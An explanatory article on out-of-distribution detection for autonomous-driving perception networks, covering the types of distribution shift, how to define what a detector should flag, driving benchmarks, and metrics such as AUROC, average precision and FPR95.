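# Out-of-distribution detection for camera and lidar perception networks

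## Perception networks and the limits of their training data

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input to a trained model differs from the data the model learned from. On a vehicle, the model is usually a perception network, a neural network that turns camera and lidar readings into a description of the surroundings, including the road, cars and pedestrians. People label a large set of recordings by hand, and training adjusts the network until its output matches their labels. The labels come from a fixed list, and the recordings come from particular places, seasons and sensors. If a sofa falls off a truck, the network still produces output for it in the same format as for a car. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to mark that output as unreliable.

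### Images, lidar scans and the two main tasks

A camera image is a grid of pixels, each of which stores the strength of the red, green and blue light arriving from one direction. Images in driving research commonly have about two million pixels. A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, which locates each reflecting spot in space. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) represents a scan as a set of N points (x, y, z, i), where x, y and z are coordinates and i is the intensity, or strength, of the returning light. A lidar's beams fan out at different vertical angles. The sensor behind nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, has 32 beams, and some newer research vehicles carry sensors with 128.

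A camera image is dense and rich in colour and texture, but it does not measure depth directly and it degrades in poor light. A lidar scan records three-dimensional geometry by day or night, but it is sparse, and the gaps between beams widen with distance. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, recorded objects on roads with a 128-beam lidar. The objects were typically less than a metre high and returned fewer than 50 points on average.

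The two main tasks of perception networks with this data are semantic segmentation and object detection. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel or lidar point a class label, including background such as road and sky. Object detection draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence value. A common type of detector starts from many candidate regions, computes a score per class for each, discards low-scoring candidates and removes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one. A segmentation network must therefore label every pixel of an unfamiliar object, whereas a detector can return no box for it.

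### A closed list of classes

Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, is an example of how classes are chosen. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, filmed in 50 cities, most of them German, and had annotators outline the contents of 5,000 images in detail, which took more than an hour and a half per image on average. The annotators used 30 classes, and the team then dropped those that were too rare, leaving 19: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found that dataset builders often define an unknown object as one outside the Cityscapes classes.

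Sorting inputs into a fixed list of this kind is called closed-set classification, and each entry on the list is a known class. Parts of an image without a known-class label are void regions. In the supplement to their paper, Cordts and colleagues define one void label for movable things that fit no other category, such as luggage, animals, chairs and tables. Some chairs may well appear in the training images, but training skips void pixels, so they have no effect on the network. The recordings also cover a limited range of conditions, because the team filmed in spring, summer and autumn and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. Cityscapes describes its images as daytime scenes in good or medium weather.

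For each pixel, the last layer of a segmentation network computes one raw number per known class, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more the network's calculation favours that class. The softmax function then turns the 19 logits z₁ to z₁₉ into 19 probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₉))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. Adding the same amount to all 19 logits leaves every probability unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. Softmax probabilities therefore show only how the known classes compare with one another, not whether all 19 fit badly.

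Suppose an armchair lies in the lane, and for one pixel on its backrest the network computes a logit of 3 for fence, 2 for car and 0 for each of the other 17 classes. Softmax gives fence 45%, car 17% and every other class about 2%, so the pixel is labelled fence. If the logit for fence had been 6, its probability would have been 94%, and the output would look like a confident detection of a fence. Even if all 19 logits were equal, giving each class about 5%, the usual rule of picking the largest would still produce a known label. Adding a twentieth class for everything else would require training examples of everything else. Some methods take these examples from void regions, but Nekrasov and colleagues warn that what a network learns there may not carry over to objects on real roads.

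It is easy to make a neural network give a confident answer to a meaningless input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, and its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91%. They attribute such high confidence partly to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns a small difference between logits into a large difference between probabilities.

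The same thing happens with real objects and driving sensors. In the lidar experiments of *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024), segmentation networks often mistook trailers for cars, and they confused walls, which were outside the known classes, with fences, buildings and vegetation. Some mistakes of this kind matter much more than others. A vehicle that mistakes a trailer for a car will probably still keep clear of it, while one that mistakes a pallet for road surface may drive over it. Object detectors may misclassify an unfamiliar object or miss it entirely, as Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*. A missed object, called an ignored object, has no box and therefore no confidence value that could look suspicious.

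### OOD scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same mix of classes and conditions as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs in object category, appearance or conditions. The armchair is an example of semantic shift (a new category), while a familiar street under snow is an example of covariate shift (a change in how known classes look).

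A detector computes an OOD score s(x) for an input x, which is higher when x looks less like the training data. The detector raises an alarm whenever s(x) is greater than a chosen threshold t. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the driving benchmarks, applies this procedure to lidar. Every point has a known-class label and an OOD score. If the score is above the threshold, the label changes to "outlier". Otherwise it stays the same.

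The input x can be of four kinds, and the choice decides what an alarm means:

- A score for a whole image can warn that the camera is working in fog or in an unfamiliar landscape, but it does not locate anything.
- A score for each pixel outlines the strange region in the image.
- A score for each lidar point does the same in three dimensions, which also gives the distance to the region.
- A score for each detected object tells the planning software which box to distrust, but an ignored object has no box and so receives no score.

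A threshold can produce two kinds of error. A missed unknown is an OOD input that scores below t, so its wrong label is accepted. A false alarm is an ID input that scores above t. For a given scoring method, lowering the threshold catches more unknowns but causes more false alarms. Reducing both errors together requires a scoring method that separates OOD from ID inputs more cleanly.

False alarms are hard to limit because there are so many ordinary inputs. If one ordinary pixel in a thousand exceeds the threshold, a two-megapixel image contains about 2,000 false alarms, and a camera running at 17 frames a second, as the Cityscapes camera did, produces about 34,000 per second. Unknown objects account for far less of the data. Yan and colleagues labelled about 1.5 million points on unknown objects in 8,037 scans, or roughly 190 points per scan. They had chosen or staged those scenes to include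 unknown objects, whereas most scans from an ordinary drive would contain none.

### Road debris in crash statistics

Crashes involving road debris give a rough idea of what is at stake. Nekrasov and colleagues introduce their dataset with figures of more than 50,000 crashes, 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014. These are yearly averages from *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011-2014* (Tefft, 2016), published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American non-profit research organisation. The foundation's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) gives a newer estimate for 2018 to 2023.

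| Period | Source | Crashes per year | Injuries per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | Tefft | 50,658 (42,066–59,250) | 9,805 (7,714–11,896) | 125 (104–144) |
| 2018–2023 | AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety | 53,287 (47,314–59,260) | 5,467 (4,825–6,109) | 72 (55–89) |

*United States, police-reported crashes; 95% confidence intervals in brackets.*

The lower death toll is not evidence that roads became safer. National crash databases do not specifically record debris, so both studies counted crashes that might have involved it and multiplied by the share confirmed through a closer reading of individual reports. For the earlier period, that reading covered 132 crashes, too few to calculate a separate share for severe ones. For the later period, it covered 901 police reports from Michigan, in which debris was the real factor less often in severe crashes than in minor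 ones. The foundation advises against comparing the two sets of results.

Among the 426 confirmed cases in the Michigan reports, tyres were the most common debris, with 68 occurrences. Sofas and chairs appeared six times each, and mattresses or box springs seven times. An armchair in the lane is therefore an uncommon but real hazard.

These figures describe crashes on American roads in general and cannot show how often a perception network would have failed in the same place. The debris category also doesn't exactly match the set of objects unknown to a network. It includes fallen trees in the road, for which a network trained on Cityscapes at least has the label "vegetation", and excludes live animals, which such a network has no label for.

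Crashes that followed an attempt to avoid an object made up about a tenth of all debris crashes in the later period but 49% of the deaths. The foundation notes that hitting debris is sometimes less dangerous than swerving suddenly. This matters for the choice of threshold because a false alarm that makes an automated vehicle brake hard or change lane could carry some of the same risk, depending on how the vehicle responds.

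### From Lost and Found to DriveOSS

Li and colleagues trace research on recognising unfamiliar inputs, now called out-of-distribution detection, to work on novelty detection in the early 2000s and on open-set recognition in the 2010s. For driving, two publications from the autumn of 2016 are a convenient starting point.

In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), from the carmaker Daimler and its university partners, placed 37 types of obstacle, including a pallet and a football, in 13 street settings and filmed them with a stereo camera. They produced 112 video sequences with 2,104 labelled frames, which they believed to be the first public dataset devoted mainly to small hazards and lost cargo. Their detector relied on geometry. They argued that machine learning was difficult to apply directly because the type of object was unknown by definition. By December of the same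 year, *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) had applied deep learning to the same data.

The second publication, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, studied small images, text and speech, not driving. They found that softmax probabilities are poor measures of confidence, but that the highest probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for correctly classified ones, so it can serve as a simple score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Their score is still a standard baseline, and Yan and colleagues include it in their comparison ten years later.

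The two lines of research met in 2019, when Fishyscapes and StreetHazards provided driving scenes for testing such scores pixel by pixel. *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* (2019) addressed the detection of unknown objects in lidar point clouds. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) added photographs from the web and new recordings of obstacles, and CODA (2022) added boxes around unusual objects in camera images, many of them paired with lidar scans. Public lidar data did not reach the same level of detail until 2025, when Nekrasov and colleagues published a dataset that labels individual points on real road obstacles, but only in clear daytime weather. DriveOSS, from October 2026, combines a 128-beam lidar with six cameras and covers clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night-time scenes. Its unknown objects include ladders, shopping carts and three kinds of chair.

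## Deciding what the detector should flag

DriveOSS contains unfamiliar ladders as well as snow, and a team building a detector for such scenes must decide whether the detector should flag the ladder, the snow or both. The team needs to decide this before choosing a score or a test, because the decision determines which alarms count as correct. An alarm on a snowy street with no strange objects is correct if the detector is meant to find bad conditions, but false if it is meant to find lost cargo.

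### Semantic and covariate shift

Let X stand for an input, such as an image or part of one, and Y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of the two. A distribution shift is a difference between P(X, Y) in the training data and P(X, Y) on the road. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish two types:

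- In covariate shift, P(X) changes while the set of labels stays the same. Most definitions add that P(Y | X) stays the same, which means that any given image keeps its correct label.
- In semantic shift, P(Y) changes because categories appear that the training labels do not include.

*TrustLoRA* (2025) gives a simpler test of semantic shift for a single object: y ∉ 𝒴, where y is the object's true category and 𝒴 is the set of training labels. This is safer than comparing the label distribution P(Y), which can change even when every object has a known label. For example, a motorway has more trucks and fewer cyclists than a city street.

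Researchers disagree on whether semantic shift changes P(X). Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, first define it as a change in P(Y | X) with P(X) unchanged. Yang and colleagues note that a shift in P(Y) naturally shifts P(X) too. Their account fits road scenes better, because images of kangaroos contain shapes and textures that the training images lacked. It also explains why a score that measures only how unusual an image looks tends to respond to both types of shift.

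Wang and colleagues offer a second definition, which treats semantic and covariate shift as separate axes. Semantic attributes determine an object's category, while covariate attributes, such as lighting, can vary without changing it. In their example, a vehicle's network has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle is a semantic shift, a car at night is a covariate shift, and a bicycle at night lies far along both axes.

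Separating semantic from covariate changes is useful in practice because a classifier is trained to respond to semantic attributes and ignore covariate ones, so it should react differently to each. The class list determines which attributes are semantic. Cityscapes has separate classes for a person and a rider, so getting on a bicycle changes someone's class, while opening an umbrella does not.

### Five cases on the road

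The table assumes a network trained on the daytime images of Cityscapes. Where a correct label exists, the third column is only a rough judgement.

| Case | Shift | Is the output likely to be wrong? | What the vehicle needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo on the road | Semantic | Always, as no class fits | An alarm with a location, and room for sudden movement |
| Pedestrian in an unusual costume | Covariate | Sometimes | The label "person", or an alarm if the network chooses another label |
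| Familiar street in fog | Covariate | More often as distance grows | Lower speed and a warning about visibility |
| New model of bus | Covariate | Rarely | Normal treatment as a bus |
| Debris at night | Both | Always for the debris, sometimes for its surroundings | An alarm with a location, early enough to brake gently |

A novelty is benign if it differs from the training data without making the network's output wrong or dangerous, as when the network correctly labels a new model of bus. This depends on the network as well as the object. If the new model has mirrored sides and the network labels the reflections as road, the detector should flag the bus.

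An alarm alone does not determine what the vehicle should do. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) points out that a vehicle needs to respond differently to an animal than to lost cargo. It also contrasts a billboard beside the road with a moving pedestrian in an unfamiliar outfit. If an alarm replaced the correct label "person" with "unknown", the planning software would lose its best indication of how the pedestrian might move.

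Another reason debris is hard to flag at night is that darkness can raise the OOD score of the whole image. The detector then has to score the debris higher than a road surface that also looks unfamiliar.

### What "near" means, and other disputed words

A near-distribution input is an OOD input that closely resembles the training data, while a "far" one differs greatly. Whether an input is near or far depends on how similarity is measured. A trailer is close to a car in meaning, while a sheet of grey cardboard is far from road surface in meaning but close to it in colour. Similarity can also change from layer to layer within a network. When Wang and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to a network trained on animals and vehicles, its early layers responded to them very differently than to familiar images, but the difference was smaller in its later layers.

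*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found cases where OOD inputs were easier to detect when they were more similar to ID data. Researchers often assume the opposite and use "near" to mean "hard to detect". One of the paper's networks classified reddish skin lesions, and the OOD inputs were photographs with ink marks on the skin. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD item scores higher than a random ID item. For one widely used score, it was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembled the lesions, than for black ink.

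A controlled test on chest X-rays supports the finding. The researchers trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and added small squares of varying brightness as OOD marks. AUROC was on average 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the hearts and retrained the network, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones. The size of the effect may be different in driving, because the test used medical images and the effect concerns marks that are already hard to detect. The result is still a good reason to name the measure of similarity whenever a test claims to use "near" inputs.

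Surveys also attach different meanings to the names of the task:

- For Yang and colleagues, anomaly detection covers both types of shift. Open-set recognition and OOD detection usually share one aim, to find new categories while still classifying the known ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* also equates the last two for classification.
- Wang and colleagues link open-set recognition with semantic shift and OOD detection with covariate shift.
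- Shoeb and colleagues use "anomaly" for a rare example within the known distribution, such as an atypical vehicle, and "OOD" for an object from an unknown category.
- *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) calls a zebra among horses an anomaly and a new breed of horse a novelty.

The new bus might therefore count as an anomaly under one survey's definitions and a novelty under another's, so a requirement only to "detect anomalies" doesn't specify whether the detector should flag it.

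### The case for flagging new categories only

Developers want a network to cope with changed conditions. If it labels a wet street as accurately as a dry one, training has succeeded, and flagging the wet street would discard a good result. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that counting known classes in changed conditions as OOD contradicts the goal of generalising beyond the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds that common network designs and training methods are meant to keep the output stable under such changes. The output is therefore a poor place to look for signs of them.

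New categories involve no such conflict, because a network cannot correctly label a kangaroo if no class on its list fits, however well it generalises. Test data for new categories is also easier to label, because annotators need only the class list, and their labels apply to every network that uses that list.

The main weakness of flagging only new categories is that fog can hide a pedestrian without adding a new category. Designing a detector for new categories also doesn't guarantee that it will flag only those. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that detectors that reject many new categories also reject many correctly classified images with changed conditions.

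### The case for flagging any departure from the training data

Safety engineers start from the evidence for a system, which covers only the conditions in which it was tested. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes those conditions as the operational design domain, the places and circumstances for which developers designed the vehicle. Safety guarantees no longer hold outside that domain, even if the network happens to be right.

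The training data may not cover the whole design domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser for the European market. The network has not learned Chinese signs, which are outside its design domain. It may also not have learned a rare European sign from the few images available, even though that sign is inside the domain.

Covariate shift deserves attention because it can cause failures without any visible sign. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) want to detect it whatever the network's task, since a change in image statistics can reveal a faulty sensor. A deteriorating camera needs repair even if the network's labels are still correct. Yang and colleagues accept that in some high-risk uses, such as medical image classification, a model should answer only when the input matches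 its training data.

The policy is hard to apply on public roads because almost every scene is new in some way. Anthony and colleagues argue that nobody can fix an absolute boundary in advance, because doing so would assume a perfect detector. A vehicle that reacted to every new bus, shopfront and angle of sunlight would not be very useful.

### The case for flagging only wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for what matters, which is whether the network is wrong. Let f(x) be the network's output and Ω(x) the correct answer. They define the model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

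D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor accepts every input that the network labels correctly and rejects all others. Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope detection. Unlike a perfect OOD detector, such a monitor accepts unfamiliar inputs that the network labels correctly and rejects familiar inputs that the network mislabels.

In one experiment, brightening small photographs of animals and vehicles reduced classification accuracy from 94% to 80% at a brightness factor of 2, 55% at 3 and 38% at 4. The OOD boundary is hard to draw because there is no obvious brightness at which the images become OOD, but each classification is clearly right or wrong.

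Their main experiment measured how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They paired each of three datasets of small images with nine OOD sets: three with new categories, three with altered brightness, sharpness or resolution, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 combinations. They simulated the perfect detector by using the true ID and OOD labels.

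For new categories, the perfect detector was right to reject every image, since the network could not have classified it correctly. But in at least half of the 18 combinations, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and the missed errors were all on familiar images. With altered images and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct outputs. Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that they ranked differently by OOD detection than by errors caught.

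The 7% depends heavily on the mix of inputs. Suppose a network mislabels 500 of 10,000 familiar images and all 10,000 images of new categories. A perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. With only 100 images of new categories, it catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17%. Unknown objects are rare in ordinary driving, so Guérin and colleagues' argument is stronger there than their figures suggest.

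Nobody can label errors in advance for inputs that nobody has foreseen. Guérin and colleagues describe their criterion as easy to compute because labelled datasets exist, and they don't need examples of errors to build a monitor. But a measured success rate covers only the errors in the test set. Tests with new categories also use a limited sample of objects, but we know beforehand that any object outside the class list will get a wrong label, whereas we have no such rule for predicting which foggy streets a network will misread.

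Viviers and colleagues raise a related objection to model-specific criteria, which is that each model has its own set of inputs to reject. An alarm that was correct before a software update may be false after it. Some errors, such as a kerb edge misplaced by one pixel, need no alarm.

### A specification to copy

For a road vehicle, a detector with two separate outputs can combine the best parts of these positions. An object alarm covers new categories on the road, which the network is certain to mislabel. A condition warning covers fog, darkness and sensor faults, and its limit can be based on measured error. Guérin and colleagues mention a suitable rule, under which a set of images counts as OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a level the user has chosen. This rule suits weather and lighting because it applies to a set rather than a single image.

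The distance range should follow from the vehicle's stopping distance, d = vt + v²/(2a), where v is speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a half-second delay and gentle or wet-road braking at 3 m/s², the stopping distance is about 39 metres. Hodge and colleagues also ask for measurable targets, such as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, instead of a "robust" detector.

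The example below is for a town vehicle with a top speed of 50 km/h. Its numbers are illustrative, and the team will set X and Y once it has test results.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Network | Named software version with the 19 Cityscapes classes |
| Unit flagged | Object alarm: one connected region of pixels or lidar points. Condition warning: one camera or lidar over a period of two seconds |
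| Shifts covered by the object alarm | Any object outside the class list, by day or night and in rain, snow or fog |
| Shifts covered by the condition warning | Weather, light or sensor faults that reduce accuracy on labelled recordings below 90% of its clear-day value |
| Distance and area | Up to 40 m ahead, in the vehicle's path and 1 m to either side |
| Smallest object | 15 cm high |
| No object alarm for | New models of known vehicles and people in costume, if the label is correct; shadows, puddles and repaired asphalt; fog or darkness alone; billboards and other objects outside the area |
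| Error limits | At least Y% of unknown objects found, with a false positive rate of at most X% |

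## Choosing test data and metrics

The example specification leaves two values blank, the share of unknown objects the detector must find (Y) and the maximum false positive rate (X). To fill them in, the team needs labelled images of objects outside the class list. Ordinary recordings contain very few of these, and placing objects on a busy road to record more would be dangerous. Researchers have instead placed objects on quiet streets, collected photographs from the web, pasted objects into existing images, built scenes in a simulator or removed known classes from the training data.

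### Staged and web-sourced objects

Lost and Found is a natural first choice because its staged obstacles have real shadows and were recorded with a real camera. Pinggera and colleagues split the dataset into training and test parts with different locations. The test part has 1,068 labelled frames and 35 objects, but only nine of those objects are missing from the training part, so a detector trained on that part has already seen the other 26.

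The labels in Lost and Found cover only obstacles and free road. When Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) scored whole images from the dataset in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, a garbage bin that their detector had flagged counted as a false alarm because it had no obstacle label. The dataset also labels children and bicycles as obstacles, although neither is out-of-distribution for networks trained on Cityscapes. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* removed the images containing them and some with invalid labels. The filtered set, LostAndFound-NoKnown, has 1,043 images and 1,709 obstacles, but many frames are near-copies from the same video and the obstacles belong to only seven broad types.

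*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) relabelled part of Lost and Found so that the background is evaluated too. A detector must then score an obstacle higher than buildings and trees, not just asphalt. This version has 100 public validation images and 275 test images with hidden labels.

The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan shows 31 types of object, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, placed on roads in Switzerland and Germany. Its 327 test images contain 388 obstacles on gravel, brick, cracked asphalt and wet roads, with some scenes in snow or at night. None of the methods tested performed consistently across these surfaces, and cracks and fallen leaves could cause false alarms. The track therefore tests how methods handle benign novelty, which Lost and Found, filmed with the same camera setup as Cityscapes, mostly does not.

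Photographs from the web show things that are hard to stage, such as large animals. Lis and colleagues collected 60 such photographs for RoadAnomaly. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) left RoadAnomaly out of its main experiments because the test set is small. Shoeb and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its camera positions differ too much from those of a vehicle. The anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan extends RoadAnomaly to 100 test images with 26 types of unknown object, which may appear anywhere in the scene. These objects fill 14% of the pixels, compared with 0.12% in the obstacle track.

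### Pasted, simulated and held-out objects

Pasting objects into existing images takes little effort and gives exact labels. For Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues cut objects such as cats, sofas and aeroplanes out of a general photo collection and pasted them into Cityscapes validation images. The dataset has 30 public images and 1,000 hidden test images. They also added synthetic fog to some backgrounds so that nobody could find the objects by comparing each image with the Cityscapes original.

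The risk is that a detector learns to notice the pasting instead of the object. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, point out that the light on a pasted object may come from the wrong direction and that its orientation often looks unnatural. Results on Web, a third part of Fishyscapes, suggest how much such details matter. Between the March and June 2019 editions of Web, Blum and colleagues improved the blending and used newly collected objects. One detector's average precision (explained below) fell from 79% to 42%. It was 4% on the real obstacles of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, although those objects are also much smaller. Web was meant to expose overfitting through regular updates, but Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), in *From Pixel to Mask*, found no updates after August 2022.

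Fishyscapes Static contains pasted objects, which is a further problem when the detector was also trained with pasted objects. Shoeb and colleagues exclude it because a good score may then result from training on pasted images.

StreetHazards places 250 three-dimensional models in a driving simulator instead of pasting objects into images, and the simulator renders them with the correct lighting. Its 1,500 test images come from two virtual towns absent from the training data. The network must first learn 12 classes from 5,125 simulated images, so the result does not transfer directly to a network trained on real streets. The models include whales and pirate ships, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that their sizes and positions may be unrealistic.

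The same team made BDD-Anomaly from BDD100K, a large set of real American driving images. They chose motorcycles, trains and bicycles as the unknown classes and removed every image containing one from training, which left 810 images for testing. The objects look natural because they were part of the original scenes. However, the test covers only three classes, and Cityscapes includes all of them, so it suits only networks trained without those classes. SegmentMeIfYouCan also reports that some known objects are labeled as anomalies. Scores are not always comparable, because a variant used in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) keeps bicycles as a known class.

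*CODA* (2022) tests object detectors instead of segmentation networks. Its 1,500 scenes come from three existing driving datasets and contain about four unusual objects each. Standard detectors trained on driving data reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8%. This is the share of objects found, averaged over several thresholds for how closely the predicted boxes must match the labeled ones. Nekrasov and colleagues warn that some of the objects, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also appear in the training data. CODA can therefore show that a detector misses uncommon objects, but the team needs to compare CODA's classes with those in the training data before calling the objects unknown.

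| Benchmark | Origin of the unknown objects | Test images | Variety | Area scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Staged | 1,068 | 35 objects in 5 locations | Road |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | Staged, filtered | 1,043 | 1,709 obstacles of 7 types | Road |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Staged, relabelled | 275 | Small road obstacles | Whole scene |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted | 1,000 | Objects from 12 classes | Whole scene |
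| RoadAnomaly | Web | 60 | Animals, rocks, tyres and others | Whole scene |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Web | 100 | 262 regions of 26 types | Whole scene |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | Staged | 327 | 388 obstacles of 31 types | Road |
| StreetHazards | Simulated | 1,500 | 250 models | Whole scene |
| BDD-Anomaly | Held-out classes | 810 | 3 classes | Whole scene |
| CODA | Found in existing recordings | 1,500 | More than 30 categories | Labelled boxes |

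### Measuring scores pixel by pixel

Let a "positive" be a pixel on an unknown object. At a given threshold, TP is the number of such pixels that the detector flags and FN the number it misses. FP is the number of ordinary pixels it flags, and TN the number it leaves alone. Three ratios follow:

- True positive rate, also called recall: TPR = TP / (TP + FN)
- False positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN)
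- Precision: TP / (TP + FP)

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen ID pixel, so random scores give an AUROC of 50%.

Average precision (AP) summarises precision at every level of recall:

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

Here Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the n-th threshold, with thresholds ordered from highest to lowest. Many papers call this measure AUPR or AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%.

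Suppose a two-megapixel image contains 2,000 obstacle pixels, and the detector finds 95% of them with a false positive rate of 0.5%. It correctly flags 1,900 pixels, but it also flags 9,990 of the 1,998,000 ordinary pixels. Its precision, the share of flagged pixels that are obstacles, is 1,900 / (1,900 + 9,990), or 16%.

A detector with an FPR95 of 0.5% must have an AUROC of at least 94.5%. The ROC curve never falls, so recall stays at or above 95% across the remaining 99.5% of the horizontal axis, and 0.95 × 0.995 = 0.945. Both scores can look excellent even when precision is low, because they divide false alarms by the enormous number of ordinary pixels, whereas precision compares false alarms with the obstacle pixels found.

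A method can have a high AUROC but a low AP. On BDD-Anomaly, the best anomaly score that Hendrycks and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 92.6% and an AP of 5.4%. For this reason, Blum and colleagues rank methods by AP and also report FPR95.

AP has its own drawback because it depends on how common unknown pixels are. A random score gets an AP roughly equal to their share of the scored pixels. That share is about 14% in the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan and 0.3% in the obstacle track, where only the road is scored. The simple score based on the highest softmax probability has an AP of 28% in the anomaly track, about twice chance, and 16% in the obstacle track, about 50 times chance. AP values from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

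Results also depend on how a study combines its images. Hendrycks and colleagues computed each measure per image and then averaged, to save memory, while Shoeb and colleagues pooled the pixels of all images first. Suppose the road scores 0.1 and the obstacle 0.3 in a clear image, and the road scores 0.5 and the obstacle 0.7 in a foggy one. Each image alone has an AUROC of 100%. If both contain the same number of road and obstacle pixels, the pooled AUROC is 75%, because the obstacle in the clear image scores lower than the foggy road. A vehicle with one fixed threshold would face the same difficulty, so pooling gives the more realistic result.

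### The two meanings of FPR95

Segmentation papers usually count OOD as positive, so FPR95 is the share of ID pixels that the detector falsely flags when it finds 95% of OOD pixels. Several papers that score whole images or detected objects count ID as positive instead, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. The type of task does not determine which meaning applies, since Hendrycks and colleagues also score whole images but count OOD as positive.

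The two versions can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose 90% of unknown objects score higher than every known object, while the other 10% have the same spread of scores as known objects:

- With OOD as positive, finding 95% of unknown objects means catching half of the hidden 10%. The threshold must fall to the middle of the known objects' scores, so FPR95 is 50%.
- With ID as positive, the threshold lies just above 95% of the known objects. The detector accepts 95% of the hidden 10%, so FPR95 is 9.5%.

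AUROC is 95% under either convention, but AP changes because precision depends on which group counts as positive. Numbers labelled only "FPR95" therefore can't be compared across papers until the reader has checked the definition.

### Counting obstacles instead of pixels

One large obstacle can contain more pixels than dozens of small ones, so a detector can miss many small objects and still have a high AP. Component-level measures give each obstacle the same weight. A component is a group of touching pixels with the same label, including pixels that touch only at a corner. The SegmentMeIfYouCan team compares true and predicted components using an adjusted intersection over union:

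sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|

Here k is the set of pixels on one true obstacle, P is the union of all predicted components that overlap k, A is the set of pixels on other true obstacles, and the bars denote the number of pixels in a set. Removing A means that a detector isn't penalized for covering two neighbouring obstacles with one region, since drivers need to know where obstacles are but rarely how many there are.

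The second measure, positive predictive value (PPV), shows how much of a predicted component p lies on true obstacles, whose pixels form the set K:

PPV(p) = |p ∩ K| / |p|

An obstacle counts as found if its sIoU is greater than a limit τ, and as missed otherwise. A predicted component counts as a false positive if its PPV is at most τ. The component-level F1 score combines the counts:

F1(τ) = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

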